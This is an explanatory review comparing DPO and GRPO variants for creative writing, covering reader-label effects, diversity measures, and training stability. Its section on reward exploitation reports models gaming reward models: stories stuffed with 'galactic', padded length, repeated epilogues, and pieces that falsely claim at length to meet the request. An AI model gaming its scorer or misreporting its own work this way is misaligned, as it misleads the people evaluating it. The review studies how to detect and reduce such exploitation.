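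Fans are another distinct audience. Differences in taste may partly explain why crowd workers' preferences agreed only weakly with the scores of the reward model trained on votes from the Reddit story forum.

If tastes differ this much, which method ranks higher can depend on the mix of judges. Suppose writers prefer the DPO model's stories to the GRPO model's 60 per cent of the time, and other readers prefer them 40 per cent of the time. A panel of writers would rank DPO first, but a panel with one writer for every four other readers would prefer GRPO 56 per cent of the time. Neither Gurung and Lapata nor Luebbers gave the same outputs to a second kind of judge, so their results do not show whether the ranking would reverse.

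### What readers believe about the author

Ratings also depend on who readers think wrote the text. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026) reports that Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University studied this with 1,682 participants and six short stories. The abstract of an earlier version of the study, *Bot or not*, reports 1,498 participants. Each person read one story, written by either a human or AI. The researchers told half of the participants that a human had written it and the other half that ChatGPT had.

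Because the label did not always match the real author, the experiment could separate the effect of the text from that of the label. Participants rated the AI-generated writing as better and more absorbing. They also gave higher ratings when they believed a human was the author. According to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), the highest ratings went to AI stories presented as human work.

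A larger set of experiments also found that readers valued creative writing less when it was labelled as AI-generated. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments in which 27,491 participants read poems and stories by ChatGPT under different labels. Changing the style, the emotional tone or whether the characters were humans, animals or robots did not reliably reduce the effect. Justin Berg, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* that presenting the work as a collaboration between a person and an AI did not reliably reduce it either.

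A label can therefore reverse a result. If readers like an AI story 0.2 points more than a human one on a rating scale, and the AI label lowers its rating by 0.3 points, the human story will score higher in an unblinded test. In a comparison of DPO with GRPO, both texts come from a model, so an AI label might lower both ratings without changing their order. But judges who know which text comes from the "improved" system could still favour it. Gurung and Lapata guard against this by using the letters A and B as labels. *Rewarding Creativity* does not report whether readers knew which system had written each story.

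Removing the label is probably enough to hide whether a person or a model wrote a short story. In two further experiments in the Villanova study, 905 people read both kinds of story and did no better than chance at telling them apart. Those who reported expertise in AI tended to guess better, while expertise in fiction made no clear difference. Judges from a computer science department may therefore be harder to blind than novelists.

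## Diversity of outputs

Most of the human tests described so far compared single outputs. Testing diversity requires several outputs for the same prompt and a measure of how much they differ.

### Measures of diversity

One common measure of diversity is the mean embedding distance, which is the average cosine distance over all pairs of outputs. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, or list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The cosine distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction.

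A second measure is the number of semantically distinct answers. NoveltyBench, a benchmark of 100 open-ended prompts, uses a classifier to group answers with essentially the same meaning, then counts the groups.

Deviation is the distance between an output and a reference set, usually the answers the model gave before training. A model that learns to tell the same new joke every time has high deviation but no diversity.

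Each of these measures covers only the outputs for a single prompt. A model could write eight varied jokes about each headline and still use the same eight formats for every headline. To detect this repetition, Albalak and colleagues also measure the average distance between texts written for different prompts.

The measures can disagree. Suppose one model writes two very different jokes twice each, so that the distance is 0 between copies and 0.9 between the different jokes. Another model writes four jokes on one theme with different punchlines, all 0.3 apart.

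| Measure | Two jokes, each told twice | Four jokes on one theme |
|---|---|---|
| Mean embedding distance | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Distinct answers | 2 | 4 |
| Vendi score | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The first model looks twice as diverse as the second when measured by distance, but half as diverse when measured by the number of distinct answers. The Vendi score is a compromise between these measures. It uses the similarity between every pair of outputs to estimate the effective number of different outputs, which ranges from 1 when all outputs are identical to the total number of outputs when they have nothing in common.

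Measures of diversity also disagree for real models. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on general chat and found that the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench fell from 5.28 to 2.08. A measure of distinct four-word sequences hardly changed, from 93.9 to 92.8 per cent, because the trained model gave the same few answers in different words.

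### Why the shared objective narrows outputs

The best policy for the objective that DPO and GRPO share multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results. Suppose the reference model begins a story with a storm 90 per cent of the time and with a letter 10 per cent of the time. If both openings have the same reward, the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same number, so the storm is still nine times as likely as the letter, whatever the value of β.

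Now suppose the scorer gives the storm 0.1 more than the letter. The odds become 9 × exp(0.1/β) to 1.

| β | Odds of the storm | Probability of the storm | Chance that two stories open differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with equal scores | 9 to 1 | 0.90 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 11 to 1 | 0.92 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 24 to 1 | 0.96 | 7.5% |
| 0.04 | 110 to 1 | 0.99 | 1.8% |
| 0.01 | 198,000 to 1 | above 0.9999 | 0.001% |

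When β is small, a difference that few readers would notice almost eliminates the letter. The letter would need to score higher than the storm by β times the natural logarithm of 9 to become as common, which is 0.22 when β is 0.1.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) that raising β does not fully solve the loss of diversity, because it keeps the policy close to a reference model that people like less.

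The form of the penalty also affects diversity. KL(policy ‖ reference) can stay low even when the policy covers only part of the reference model's range. If the reference model tells ten jokes equally often, a policy that drops five of them and tells the rest equally often has a KL term of only 0.69. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls this behaviour mode-seeking and says that it reduces diversity. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) tested DPO with other penalties and found that KL(policy ‖ reference) usually gave the best alignment but the least varied text.

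The survey also describes a proposal by Slocum and colleagues to split the KL penalty into two terms. One rewards the policy for spreading its probability widely, and the other rewards it for staying with outputs that the reference model finds likely. If the terms have weights α and β, the best policy is proportional to

π_ref(y|x)^(β/α) × exp(r(x, y)/α)

When α equals β, this is the usual formula. When α is twice β, the exponent is one half, so two equally good openings with odds of 9 to 1 end up at 3 to 1.

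### Whether DPO and GRPO narrow at different rates

In theory, whether GRPO or DPO narrows the outputs more depends on the size of the score gap. By Vojnovic and Yun's formula, a small but consistent gap is enough to decide the outcome under GRPO when β is small, whereas under the shared objective the size of the gap matters. GRPO should therefore narrow the outputs more when gaps are small, and DPO when they are large. These predictions describe the end points of idealised training, not how quickly either method reaches them.

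No experiment described here compares the diversity of outputs from plain DPO and GRPO using the same prompts and scorer. Li and colleagues came closest by comparing GRPO with Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), which uses the DPO loss but chooses its pairs to encourage variety. The DivPO model gave 4.34 distinct answers per prompt, and the GRPO model gave 2.08. Much of that difference may come from how DivPO selects pairs. In the chat experiments that compared online DPO with GRPO, the only diversity measure was entropy, which can miss repeated ideas.

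The evidence is clearer that DPO reduces the diversity of outputs faster when it trains on fresh samples. Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for random personas, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation in a fixed format. The reward was 1 for a valid persona and 0 otherwise, so no name scored better than another. They generated 10,000 personas from each trained model and divided the number of different names, cities or occupations by the number of valid personas.

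| Model | Valid personas | Different values per valid persona | Different values in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4,551 | 24.1% | about 1,100 |
| Offline DPO | 9,925 | 20.4% | about 2,000 |
| Online DPO | 9,999 | 8.5% | about 850 |

The last two columns are averages over the three attributes, and the totals are calculated from the published percentages. Offline DPO more than doubled the number of valid personas, and a larger sample contains more repeats, so the fall from 24.1 to 20.4 per cent is not necessarily the loss of diversity that Lanchantin and colleagues take it to be. Online DPO did narrow the outputs, since it produced fewer different values in total from more than twice as many valid personas.

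The shared objective would have left the relative frequencies of valid personas unchanged, so it does not explain this collapse. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that online training compounds the loss of diversity, because once the model writes fewer different names, its next training pairs also contain fewer. GRPO may have the same problem because it also samples from the current policy.

### What changed in OLMo after DPO

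In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal and Hatzel (2026) compared the versions of the open model OLMo 3 7B that its developers released after SFT, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. They also examined stories from eight other sources, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and people on Reddit's writing-prompt forum. Each source supplied two stories for each of 44 prompts.

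In each comparison, a judge decided which of two candidate stories had a plot closer to a reference story's. A source's self-similarity is how often the judge picked the candidate from the same source as the reference. A high rate means the source's two stories for a prompt are more alike than stories from different sources.

The SFT version of OLMo had the lowest self-similarity of all the models, at 62.6 per cent when an embedding model made the choices and 66.7 per cent when GPT-5 did. The DPO and reinforcement-learning versions both had high self-similarity, and the stories from one closely resembled those from the other. Human stories had a self-similarity of 30.8 per cent in the embedding test.

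Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely words more often, had little effect after DPO. When the researchers raised it from 0.2 to 1.0, the SFT version's self-similarity, as measured by a small model trained to make these choices, fell from 99.2 to 76.9 per cent, while that of the later versions barely changed. Showing the models all the earlier stories and asking for something as different as possible reduced self-similarity somewhat, but the models' stories still resembled each other more than they resembled human ones.

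Human annotators largely confirmed the gap between people and models. In 28 sets where the reference was a model's story, they judged another model's story closer to it than a human's story 91 per cent of the time. Pairs of annotators agreed on 86 per cent of the 100 sets they judged.

The DPO stage introduced new preference data as well as the DPO loss, so either could have caused the change after SFT. The reinforcement-learning stage began from the DPO version, so the similar results for the last two versions do not show that the two methods narrow outputs equally. Self-similarity also depends on which other sources are in the comparison. Human stories scored 50.0 per cent when GPT-5 compared them only with stories from the OLMo versions, and 6.8 per cent when it compared them with stories from the commercial models.

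### Weighting DPO pairs by deviation

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, multiply the DPO loss for each pair by a weight δ_w, which is larger when the chosen story is unusual:

δ_w × DPO loss

The researchers call this diversified DPO (DDPO). Each pair's weight starts as the chosen story's average embedding distance from the other stories for the same prompt. They then rescale the weights so that the most typical story gets 0 and the weights for a prompt add up to the number of stories. For example, four stories with average distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 get weights of 0, 0.67, 1.33 and 2, so a pair has no effect on training if its chosen story is the most typical, and counts double if its chosen story is the most unusual.

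If a prompt has only two stories, each is equally far from the other, so both get a weight of 1 and DDPO is the same as ordinary DPO. At least half of the training prompts had only two stories.

Chung and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B offline on 421,330 stories that Reddit users had written for 95,805 prompts, using votes to determine which story in each pair was better. They then generated four stories for each of 1,000 new prompts, estimated quality with a reward model trained on the votes, and measured embedding distance for both meaning and style.

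The best version used both kinds of distance in its weights. The Llama model trained this way wrote stories almost as diverse in meaning as the human ones and slightly less diverse in style. Its estimated quality was close to that of the best commercial models. The quality scores are rough, since the reward model's predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.51 with the actual votes.

Ordinary DPO also produced more diverse stories than GPT-4o, even when the researchers asked GPT-4o to make each story different from its earlier ones. Chung and colleagues suggest that the variety of the human-written training stories may explain this. DPO on a model's own samples lacks that source of variety, so DPO's effect on diversity may depend heavily on who wrote the preference pairs.

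In a blind test, five of the paper's authors compared summaries of four stories from one model with summaries of four from another.

| Comparison | More diverse set | Set with the best story |
|---|---|---|
| DDPO against GPT-4o | 100% to 0% | 68% to 24% |
| DDPO against DPO | 62% to 26% | 50% to 34% |

The remaining judgements were undecided. The researchers report that the lead over DPO is statistically significant for diversity but not for quality. But Krippendorff's α for diversity in this comparison was 0.12, so the evaluators often disagreed about which set was more varied. The summaries also hid any differences in style.

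The method needs several stories per prompt. When Chung and colleagues allowed at most four, estimated quality fell, possibly because too many pairs had a weight of 0. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality to the level of DPO but reduced the gain in diversity.

### Choosing unusual winners

DivPO keeps the DPO loss but changes how preference pairs are selected. For each prompt, the model generates a pool of outputs and a reward model scores them. The chosen output is the most unusual of those scoring near the top, and the rejected output is the most typical of those scoring near the bottom.

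A setting ρ determines how much of the score range each group covers. If scores run from 0.2 to 0.9 and ρ is 30 per cent, the top group contains outputs scoring 0.69 or more and the bottom group those scoring 0.41 or less. When ρ is 0, the method pairs the best output with the worst, as is usual. To find unusual outputs, Lanchantin and colleagues used the model's own probabilities, word frequencies or an LLM judge.

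This works against the inherited imbalance. If the storm and the letter have the same score, each is in both groups, so DivPO chooses the letter, which is rarer, and rejects the storm. In the persona test, where all valid answers also tied, online DivPO raised the share of different values to 54.1 per cent, compared with 8.5 per cent for online DPO.

Lanchantin and colleagues next trained models to list five words for a story with a given title. With ρ at 30 per cent, the DivPO model used 74.6 per cent more distinct words than the DPO model, but its average reward was 6.4 per cent lower. For "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 distinct words, and "witness" appeared 11 times. The DivPO model's lists contained 58 distinct words and had the same average reward.

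To produce full stories, they gave these word lists to the original Llama model, which wrote 16 one-paragraph stories for each title.

| Source of the word lists | Different words in the stories | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

More diversity came with a lower reward, and at ρ = 10 per cent the DivPO model's output was still less varied than the original model's. DivPO had trained only the model that wrote the lists, so these results show that varied starting points lead to varied stories, but not what happens when DivPO trains the model that writes the stories.

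When Chung and colleagues compared the two methods on Reddit stories, DDPO produced more diverse results, but DivPO's results usually had slightly higher estimated quality. DivPO also discards most of the pool of stories, which is a disadvantage when people have to write them.

*Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) builds novelty, diversity, surprise and quality into preference training. It measures surprise by a response's perplexity under a reference model and quality by a reward model's score. Random words would have very high perplexity, so surprise is useful only alongside quality. The training data, called MuCE, comes from researchers who study human creativity, and was filtered to remove raters whose scores carried little information.

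### Multiplying quality by diversity in GRPO

GRPO already samples a group of outputs for each prompt, so a developer can measure their diversity during training and include it in the reward. Albalak and colleagues tested a version called Diversified GRPO (DGRPO), which adapts the idea behind DDPO. The reward for output i is

r_i = Q_i × D_i

Here D_i is the output's mean embedding distance from the rest of its group. Q_i is the reward model's score, mapped to a number between 0 and 1. Because the reward is a product, an output needs both quality and diversity to score well.

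Li and colleagues' method, DARLING, replaces embedding distance with a classifier that decides whether two outputs mean the same thing. D_i is then the share of the other outputs that differ from output i:

D_i = (number of outputs in the group that differ in meaning from output i) / (G − 1)

They give the example of four jokes about programming, two of which depend on the double meaning of "bug". Each bug joke differs from two of the other three, so its D is 2/3. The other two jokes differ from all the rest, so each has a D of 1. If the bug jokes have a quality score of 0.9 and the others 0.7, multiplying quality by D gives rewards of 0.6 for the bug jokes and 0.7 for the others. Training therefore makes the bug jokes less likely even though they are better. Once they are rare enough that a group contains only one, that joke gets the full 0.9 and training makes it more likely again. A fixed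 DPO weight cannot adjust in this way as the policy changes.

The product is a problem when the scores come from a Bradley–Terry reward model, because only the differences between such scores are meaningful. If every score were one point lower, the rewards would be −0.07 for the bug jokes and −0.3 for the others, so training would favour the repeated joke. DGRPO converts the scores first to avoid negative values, but its designers still have to decide which score counts as good enough.

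Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 chat prompts. The first two columns of scores are win rates in per cent, judged by GPT-4o.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 7.1 | 5.28 |
| DivPO | 43.5 | 54.4 | 4.34 |
| GRPO | 48.7 | 61.1 | 2.08 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 52.6 | 68.1 | 2.28 |
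| DARLING with that division | 51.6 | 69.7 | 3.35 |
| DARLING | 55.2 | 68.8 | 5.49 |

DARLING kept slightly more distinct answers than the original model and had a higher win rate than GRPO on both benchmarks. However, it both adds a diversity reward to GRPO and omits division by the standard deviation. Removing that division from plain GRPO accounts for nearly all the win-rate improvement on creative writing, but adds only 0.2 distinct answers. The diversity reward raises the number of distinct answers to 3.35 with the division and 5.49 without it.

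DARLING also increased diversity in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which gave 2.95 distinct answers before training, 2.31 after GRPO and 4.26 after DARLING. On a separate creative-writing benchmark judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both model sizes did better with DARLING than with GRPO. The 8-billion-parameter model did best on criteria such as originality and avoiding clichés.

### Creative priming

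Albalak and colleagues argue that even these rewards have a flaw, which they call the creative paradox. Training on a creative answer makes similar answers more likely, but the answer is no longer new once the model has given it.

An alternative, creative priming, trains one model to write a short piece of advice, called a primer, for a second model whose weights stay fixed. For a prompt about a time traveller's first impression of a new era, the advice in one primer was to focus on a single object that should not exist there. The second model then described a carved obsidian tablet with glowing metal strands in its cracks.

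GRPO trains the primer model on groups of eight primers per prompt. The second model writes eight answers from each primer, and the reward combines the answers' quality, diversity and deviation from the untrained model's answers. The reward also includes an LLM judge's score for the primer and measures of how much the primers differ, both for one prompt and across prompts. Without those measures, the primer model could learn to give the same advice every time.

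The researchers compared priming with DGRPO and DARLING, using Qwen3-8B throughout. They generated 64 answers for each NoveltyBench prompt. They kept an answer if a larger Qwen model rated its quality at or above the untrained model's average for that prompt, and if its distance from the nearest of 64 answers by the untrained model was at least 0.2. They then counted the distinct answers that remained. The table gives embedding distances multiplied by 100.

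| Method | Quality | Mean distance | Distinct answers | Novel, good and distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 90.5 | 12.3 | 18.1 | none, by definition |
| Untrained primer | 91.7 | 20.6 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| DGRPO | 87.5 | 26.0 | 37.1 | 6.0 |
| DARLING | 93.6 | 11.7 | 20.5 | 1.8 |
| Priming | 88.2 | 31.2 | 39.5 | 16.1 |
| DGRPO, deviation rewarded | 77.3 | 34.0 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| DARLING, deviation rewarded | 88.4 | 18.0 | 28.1 | 16.4 |
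| Priming, deviation rewarded | 85.7 | 33.4 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

When deviation was rewarded, priming produced an average of 22.8 novel, good and distinct answers per prompt, compared with 16.4 for DARLING and 7.6 for DGRPO. Without this reward, DARLING averaged only 1.8. Rewarding deviation raised DGRPO's mean distance but reduced its number of distinct answers, so the two measures again gave conflicting results.

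Some of the deviation reflects style more than ideas. The untrained model's answers averaged 261 tokens, while the models trained for deviation averaged 23 with DGRPO, 410 with DARLING and 141 with priming. DARLING used lists in 86 per cent of its answers, and DGRPO almost never did. Priming stayed closest to the untrained model's style, as measured by common function words, so more of its novelty probably lies in the content.

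Priming also used more computation, since its eight primers produced 64 answers per prompt, whereas DGRPO sampled eight. To test whether the extra computation explained the gap, the researchers trained DGRPO with larger groups, again rewarding deviation.

| DGRPO group size | Quality | Deviation | Distinct answers | Novel, good and distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 77.3 | 25.6 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
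| 16 | 74.7 | 26.9 | 33.9 | 7.9 |
| 32 | 81.5 | 28.0 | 35.8 | 15.3 |
| 64 | 69.1 | 33.5 | 24.5 | 9.7 |

Groups of 32 doubled DGRPO's result but left it well below priming, and groups of 64 did worse. Albalak and colleagues see this as evidence for the creative paradox, because reinforcing more successful answers eventually reduced creativity. The evidence is weak because the table shows one training run per group size and the results vary sharply between 16 and 64. The drop at 64 might also come from an unsuitable learning rate or from the policy learning the scorer's errors.

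Another of their experiments fits the paradox less well. They used the models trained with DGRPO and DARLING to write primers, a task neither was trained for. When the original Qwen model answered with these primers, the Vendi score of its novel and good answers was 2.8 with DGRPO's primers and 3.2 with DARLING's, compared with 1.5 with primers from an untrained model and 4.7 with primers from the model trained to write them. Direct training apparently taught the DGRPO and DARLING models something general about varied answers, as well as making particular answers more likely.

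The trained primers also worked with models they had not been trained on. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, they raised the number of distinct answers among 64 from 2.8 to 28.5, and judged quality rose slightly. Asking Sonnet for eight unlikely answers at a time, which needs no training, came close with 23.9 distinct answers, though fewer of them were both novel and good (10.1, compared with 16.8 for priming). Combining the two methods gave 44.5 distinct answers, of which 32.3 were both novel and good.

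Albalak and colleagues did not test DPO, so their results only rank ways of using GRPO. Online DPO could use the same rewards by pairing the answer in each group that has the highest product of quality and diversity with the answer that has the lowest. Training it on the same prompts would show whether DGRPO loses quality because of the GRPO update or because of the reward.

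## Stability and exploitation of the reward

DGRPO's worse results with groups of 64 might reflect optimisation problems, chance variation between runs, or a policy that had learned to exploit the scorer's errors. Researchers call all three instability, but each has different signs and remedies.

### Three kinds of instability

Divergence means that updates become so large or badly directed that they damage the model, as happened suddenly in some of the DPO chat runs. A story-writing model might start repeating one word or stop in mid-sentence. This is easy to detect because the score usually falls and the damage is visible in a few outputs. A spike in the size of the gradient can give an earlier warning. In a mathematics experiment, *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) found that the gradient under GRPO exceeded twice its median size on 7 per cent of steps and peaked at almost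 five times the median. The run still finished, so a spike doesn't always mean failure.

Results can also vary between runs with identical settings, because the random seed affects which outputs the policy samples. To measure this variation, a developer has to train with several seeds and show readers outputs from every run. Suppose three DPO runs beat the original model on 52, 58 and 61 per cent of prompts, and three GRPO runs do so on 55, 57 and 63 per cent. GRPO's average is 1.3 points higher, but runs of the same method differ by up to 9 points, so these results don't show which method is better. Collecting more votes on stories from a single run would not resolve this uncertainty.

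Reward exploitation is harder to notice than instability because the score rises as it would in successful training. Detecting it requires a measure that was not used in training. Readers could compare stories from early and late versions of the model without knowing which is which. Developers should also count how often phrases recur across prompts, to catch an ending that appears in hundreds of stories.

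*Rewarding Creativity* groups policy collapse and reward exploitation as "training instability", but the difference matters when choosing a remedy. A lower learning rate can prevent divergence, but it may only delay exploitation, since the scorer still rewards the same errors.

### The usual curve

Over-optimisation means training against a scorer beyond the point where a higher score indicates better work. Quality and score rise together at first, then quality levels off and falls while the score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in a 2022 study that later papers cite for it, using a large reward model in place of human judges.

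Suppose readers enjoy a story more with each vivid image, up to five per page, and less after that. If few stories in the reward model's training data have more than five per page, the reward model may learn that more images are always better. As training then moves the policy from two images per page to twelve, the score keeps rising, but the stories improve only up to five images and get worse after that.

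Pronesti and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on mathematics, where they could check the answers. The reward was the sum of a correctness check and a learned score for the reasoning. When they trained the model for three times as long, the learned score rose from 0.65 to 0.91 and the average answer grew from 410 to 981 tokens, but accuracy fell from 76.4 to 74.8 per cent.

### Exploitation in story writing

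In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in short stories. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model with a variant of GRPO, using a reward model that Fein and colleagues had trained on Reddit votes. They periodically tested the Qwen model on a separate creative-writing benchmark.

They also tested a remedy called Dynalize. Every five steps, a language model checks 32 recent outputs and their scores for recurring flaws that the reward model seems to score highly, and it can add one flaw at a time to a list. A second model checks every new story against the list and subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each match.

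| Training | Reward model's score, late in training | Benchmark, best version | Benchmark, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 12.19 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Dynalize | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The policy trained on the reward model alone had the higher reward score but the lower benchmark score. By the end of training, almost all its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Baldo and colleagues also describe tricks involving extra length and repeated epilogues. Retraining the reward model on the habits Dynalize had found did not prevent exploitation.

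The benchmark uses an LLM judge, so the fall in its score from 58.9 to 54.8 shows that two automatic scorers gave conflicting results. The spread of "galactic" is more direct evidence that something went wrong. The 4.1-point fall is larger than the 1.3 to 3.4 points by which GRPO beat offline DPO in the story scores of Bhaskar and colleagues' Instruct models, so the choice of when to stop a run could decide which method appears better.

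Other writing models have learned similar tricks. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes models that end a piece by explaining at length how well it meets the request, even when it does not. A model trained with GRPO and a scalar reward model wrote responses about 50 per cent longer than an SFT model's, with self-justifications more than three times as long. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) reports stock openings such as "Early morning", repetition disguised by rewording, and a reward model mildly biased towards sophisticated-sounding words.

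### Why DPO is affected too

DPO fits its implicit reward to a limited set of labels, so that reward can be wrong in the same way as a separate reward model. If the longer story wins in 65 of 100 pairs, DPO can easily reduce the loss by making longer stories more likely. The policy may then write stories longer than any that readers compared, and the loss on the training pairs can keep falling as this happens.

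The fall in DPO's win rate over repeated passes through Pipano and colleagues' Reddit summaries fits this account, although displacement probably contributed to it.

Online training gives a policy more chances to find a scorer's errors than offline training does. In Baldo and colleagues' experiment, 200 steps of 512 stories each produced 102,400 scored stories, and each batch after the first came from a policy that earlier scores had already changed. An offline dataset with one pair for each of their 12,414 prompts would have required only 24,828 stories, all from the starting model.

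### Cautious DPO before online training

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that running a cautious round of DPO, with a large β, before online training can make later exploitation of the reward worse. A developer might choose this sequence because a policy that stays close to the reference model should write text that the reward model can score reliably.

Sahoo and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, with DPO at three values of β, then trained each version online on school mathematics problems with the average score of three small reward models as the reward. They measured damage by adding up the amount by which the relative change in reward score exceeded the relative change in accuracy. The total was 31.1 for a β of 0.31, 43.0 for 1.00 and 145.8 for 2.38. They argue that a large β narrows the policy's outputs, which leaves it fewer ways to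 improve, so it exploits the reward models' errors sooner.

The evidence for this is weak. Three results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The same β also set the strength of the penalty during online training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of DPO. Entropy was almost the same for all three DPO models, at 0.81 to 0.82, and according to a proof in the paper's appendix, a larger β gives higher entropy, which contradicts the explanation.

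The damage measure is also unreliable. In the run with the smallest β, the gap between the two relative changes reached about minus three million, which implies that one of the starting values was almost zero. The measure excludes negative gaps, so it left out most of what happened in that run. The experiment gives little reason to avoid cautious DPO before training a story writer online, partly because it used problems with right answers, which stories do not have.

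### BiasGRPO

In *BiasGRPO*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) compared offline preference training, PPO and GRPO as ways to reduce social bias. Like humour, this is a subjective task with no single right answer. They trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, on about 21,000 prompts. PPO and GRPO used a small reward model trained on the judgements of three commercial language models. The offline method, which the paper calls DPO, was the IPO variant, trained on pairs written mostly by language models.

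In the table, the toxicity scores come from an automatic classifier, and lower is better. BBQ consists of questions that cannot be answered from the given facts, so the correct answer is that there is not enough information.

| Training | Toxicity, BOLD | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | BBQ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0293 | 0.0282 | 27.5% |
| Offline IPO | 0.0222 | 0.0234 | 28.2% |
| Online DPO | 0.0290 | 0.0261 | 27.6% |
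| PPO | 0.0268 | 0.0262 | 30.0% |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 0.0243 | 0.0242 | 27.8% |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 0.0140 | 0.0198 | 31.2% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 0.0124 | 0.0115 | 37.8% |

GRPO with groups of four beat offline IPO on all three measures, but the two differed in their loss, the freshness of their samples and the source of their labels. Online DPO is a closer comparison, and it hardly changed the model. The chat experiments found the reverse, with online DPO doing far better than offline DPO. The difference may mean that the model learned more from the written pairs than it could from its own samples, or that the online DPO run was too short or too gentle.

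Reddy and colleagues conclude that GRPO succeeds because it compares several outputs at once, since groups of two did much worse than groups of four. But larger groups also supply more outputs per prompt, with groups of eight supplying four times as many as groups of two. Training with small groups for longer would separate the effect of comparing more outputs at once from the effect of training on more outputs. On mathematics, Wu and colleagues found that groups of two did almost as well as groups of 16.

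The paper describes GRPO as more stable because the standard deviation of its reward averaged 0.067 during training, against 0.143 for PPO. This standard deviation does not measure divergence, variation between runs or exploitation of the reward. Four outputs for one prompt also tend to have more similar scores than outputs for different prompts, so the gap may partly reflect how each method groups its samples. The significance tests compare answers to benchmark prompts, so they do not show how much a second training run would differ.

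When the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.2, GRPO again had the lowest toxicity but did worst on BBQ, scoring 47.2 per cent, down from 48.7 before training. No human readers judged either model's outputs.

The results suggest that GRPO can learn from a rough, subjective scorer, but a model can become less toxic by becoming bland. Given a comment about a jihadist in the White House, the GRPO model continued with a harmless but mostly unrelated remark about a friend who had served in the US Army. A joke-writing model that learned to change the subject like this would be useless, even with a perfect toxicity score.

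### Ranks and softmax weights

Two variants of GRPO change how it turns scores into advantages. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, use only the order of the scores. The best of G outputs gets +2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced between them:

A_i = 2 − 4 × (rank_i − 1) / (G − 1)

Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026), in *SoftmaxGRPO*, keep the sizes of the gaps but pass the scores through an exponential:

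w_i = exp(r_i/τ) / (exp(r_1/τ) + … + exp(r_G/τ))

A_i = G × w_i − 1

The temperature τ controls how strongly the method favours the best output. When τ is large, each output's advantage is nearly proportional to its score minus the group's average. When τ is very small, almost all the weight goes to the output with the highest score.

The next table applies both formulas to three groups of four poems. The second is the group with nearly equal scores, and in the third the scorer has greatly overrated one poem. Poems with equal scores each get the average of their ranks.

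| Scores | GRPO | Ranks | Softmax, τ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 1.60, 0, −0.53, −1.07 | 2, 0.67, −0.67, −2 | 1.20, −0.19, −0.42, −0.58 |
| 0.61, 0.60, 0.60, 0.59 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | 2, 0, 0, −2 | 0.03, 0, 0, −0.03 |
| 3.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 1.73, −0.48, −0.58, −0.67 | 2, 0.67, −0.67, −2 | 3.00, −1.00, −1.00, −1.00 |

Ranks and softmax weights solve different problems. With softmax, the near-equal group has almost no effect on training, whereas ranks exaggerate its differences even more than GRPO does. In the third group, ranks still reinforce the poem scored 0.6, which is probably the best one, while GRPO and softmax both make it less likely. Ranks limit the error from the overrated poem but do not remove it, since that poem still gets +2. GRPO, by contrast, can give a single overrated poem an advantage of 3.9 in a group of 16.

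Choi and colleagues tested GOPO on summaries, chat and instruction following, with three sizes of Qwen3 model. GPT-5 compared GOPO's outputs with GRPO's after the same number of training steps. With the largest model, GOPO won 54 to 58 per cent of comparisons on summaries at the end of training and 56 to 59 per cent on chat. With the middle-sized model, it won only 49 to 54 per cent on summaries.

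GOPO often matched GRPO's best reward score in about half as many steps. But GOPO's rank-based advantages are also larger, with an average square of 1.71 in groups of eight, compared with 1 for GRPO. Choi and colleagues also found that GOPO moved away from the reference model faster. Comparing the two methods at the same step therefore mixes the effect of ranking with the effect of larger updates.

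Jia and colleagues discard even more information, because they use only wins and losses against a random member of the group, as *Rewarding Creativity* does. They report that their method resists exploitation better than GRPO with a scalar reward model, but it also uses a different scorer.

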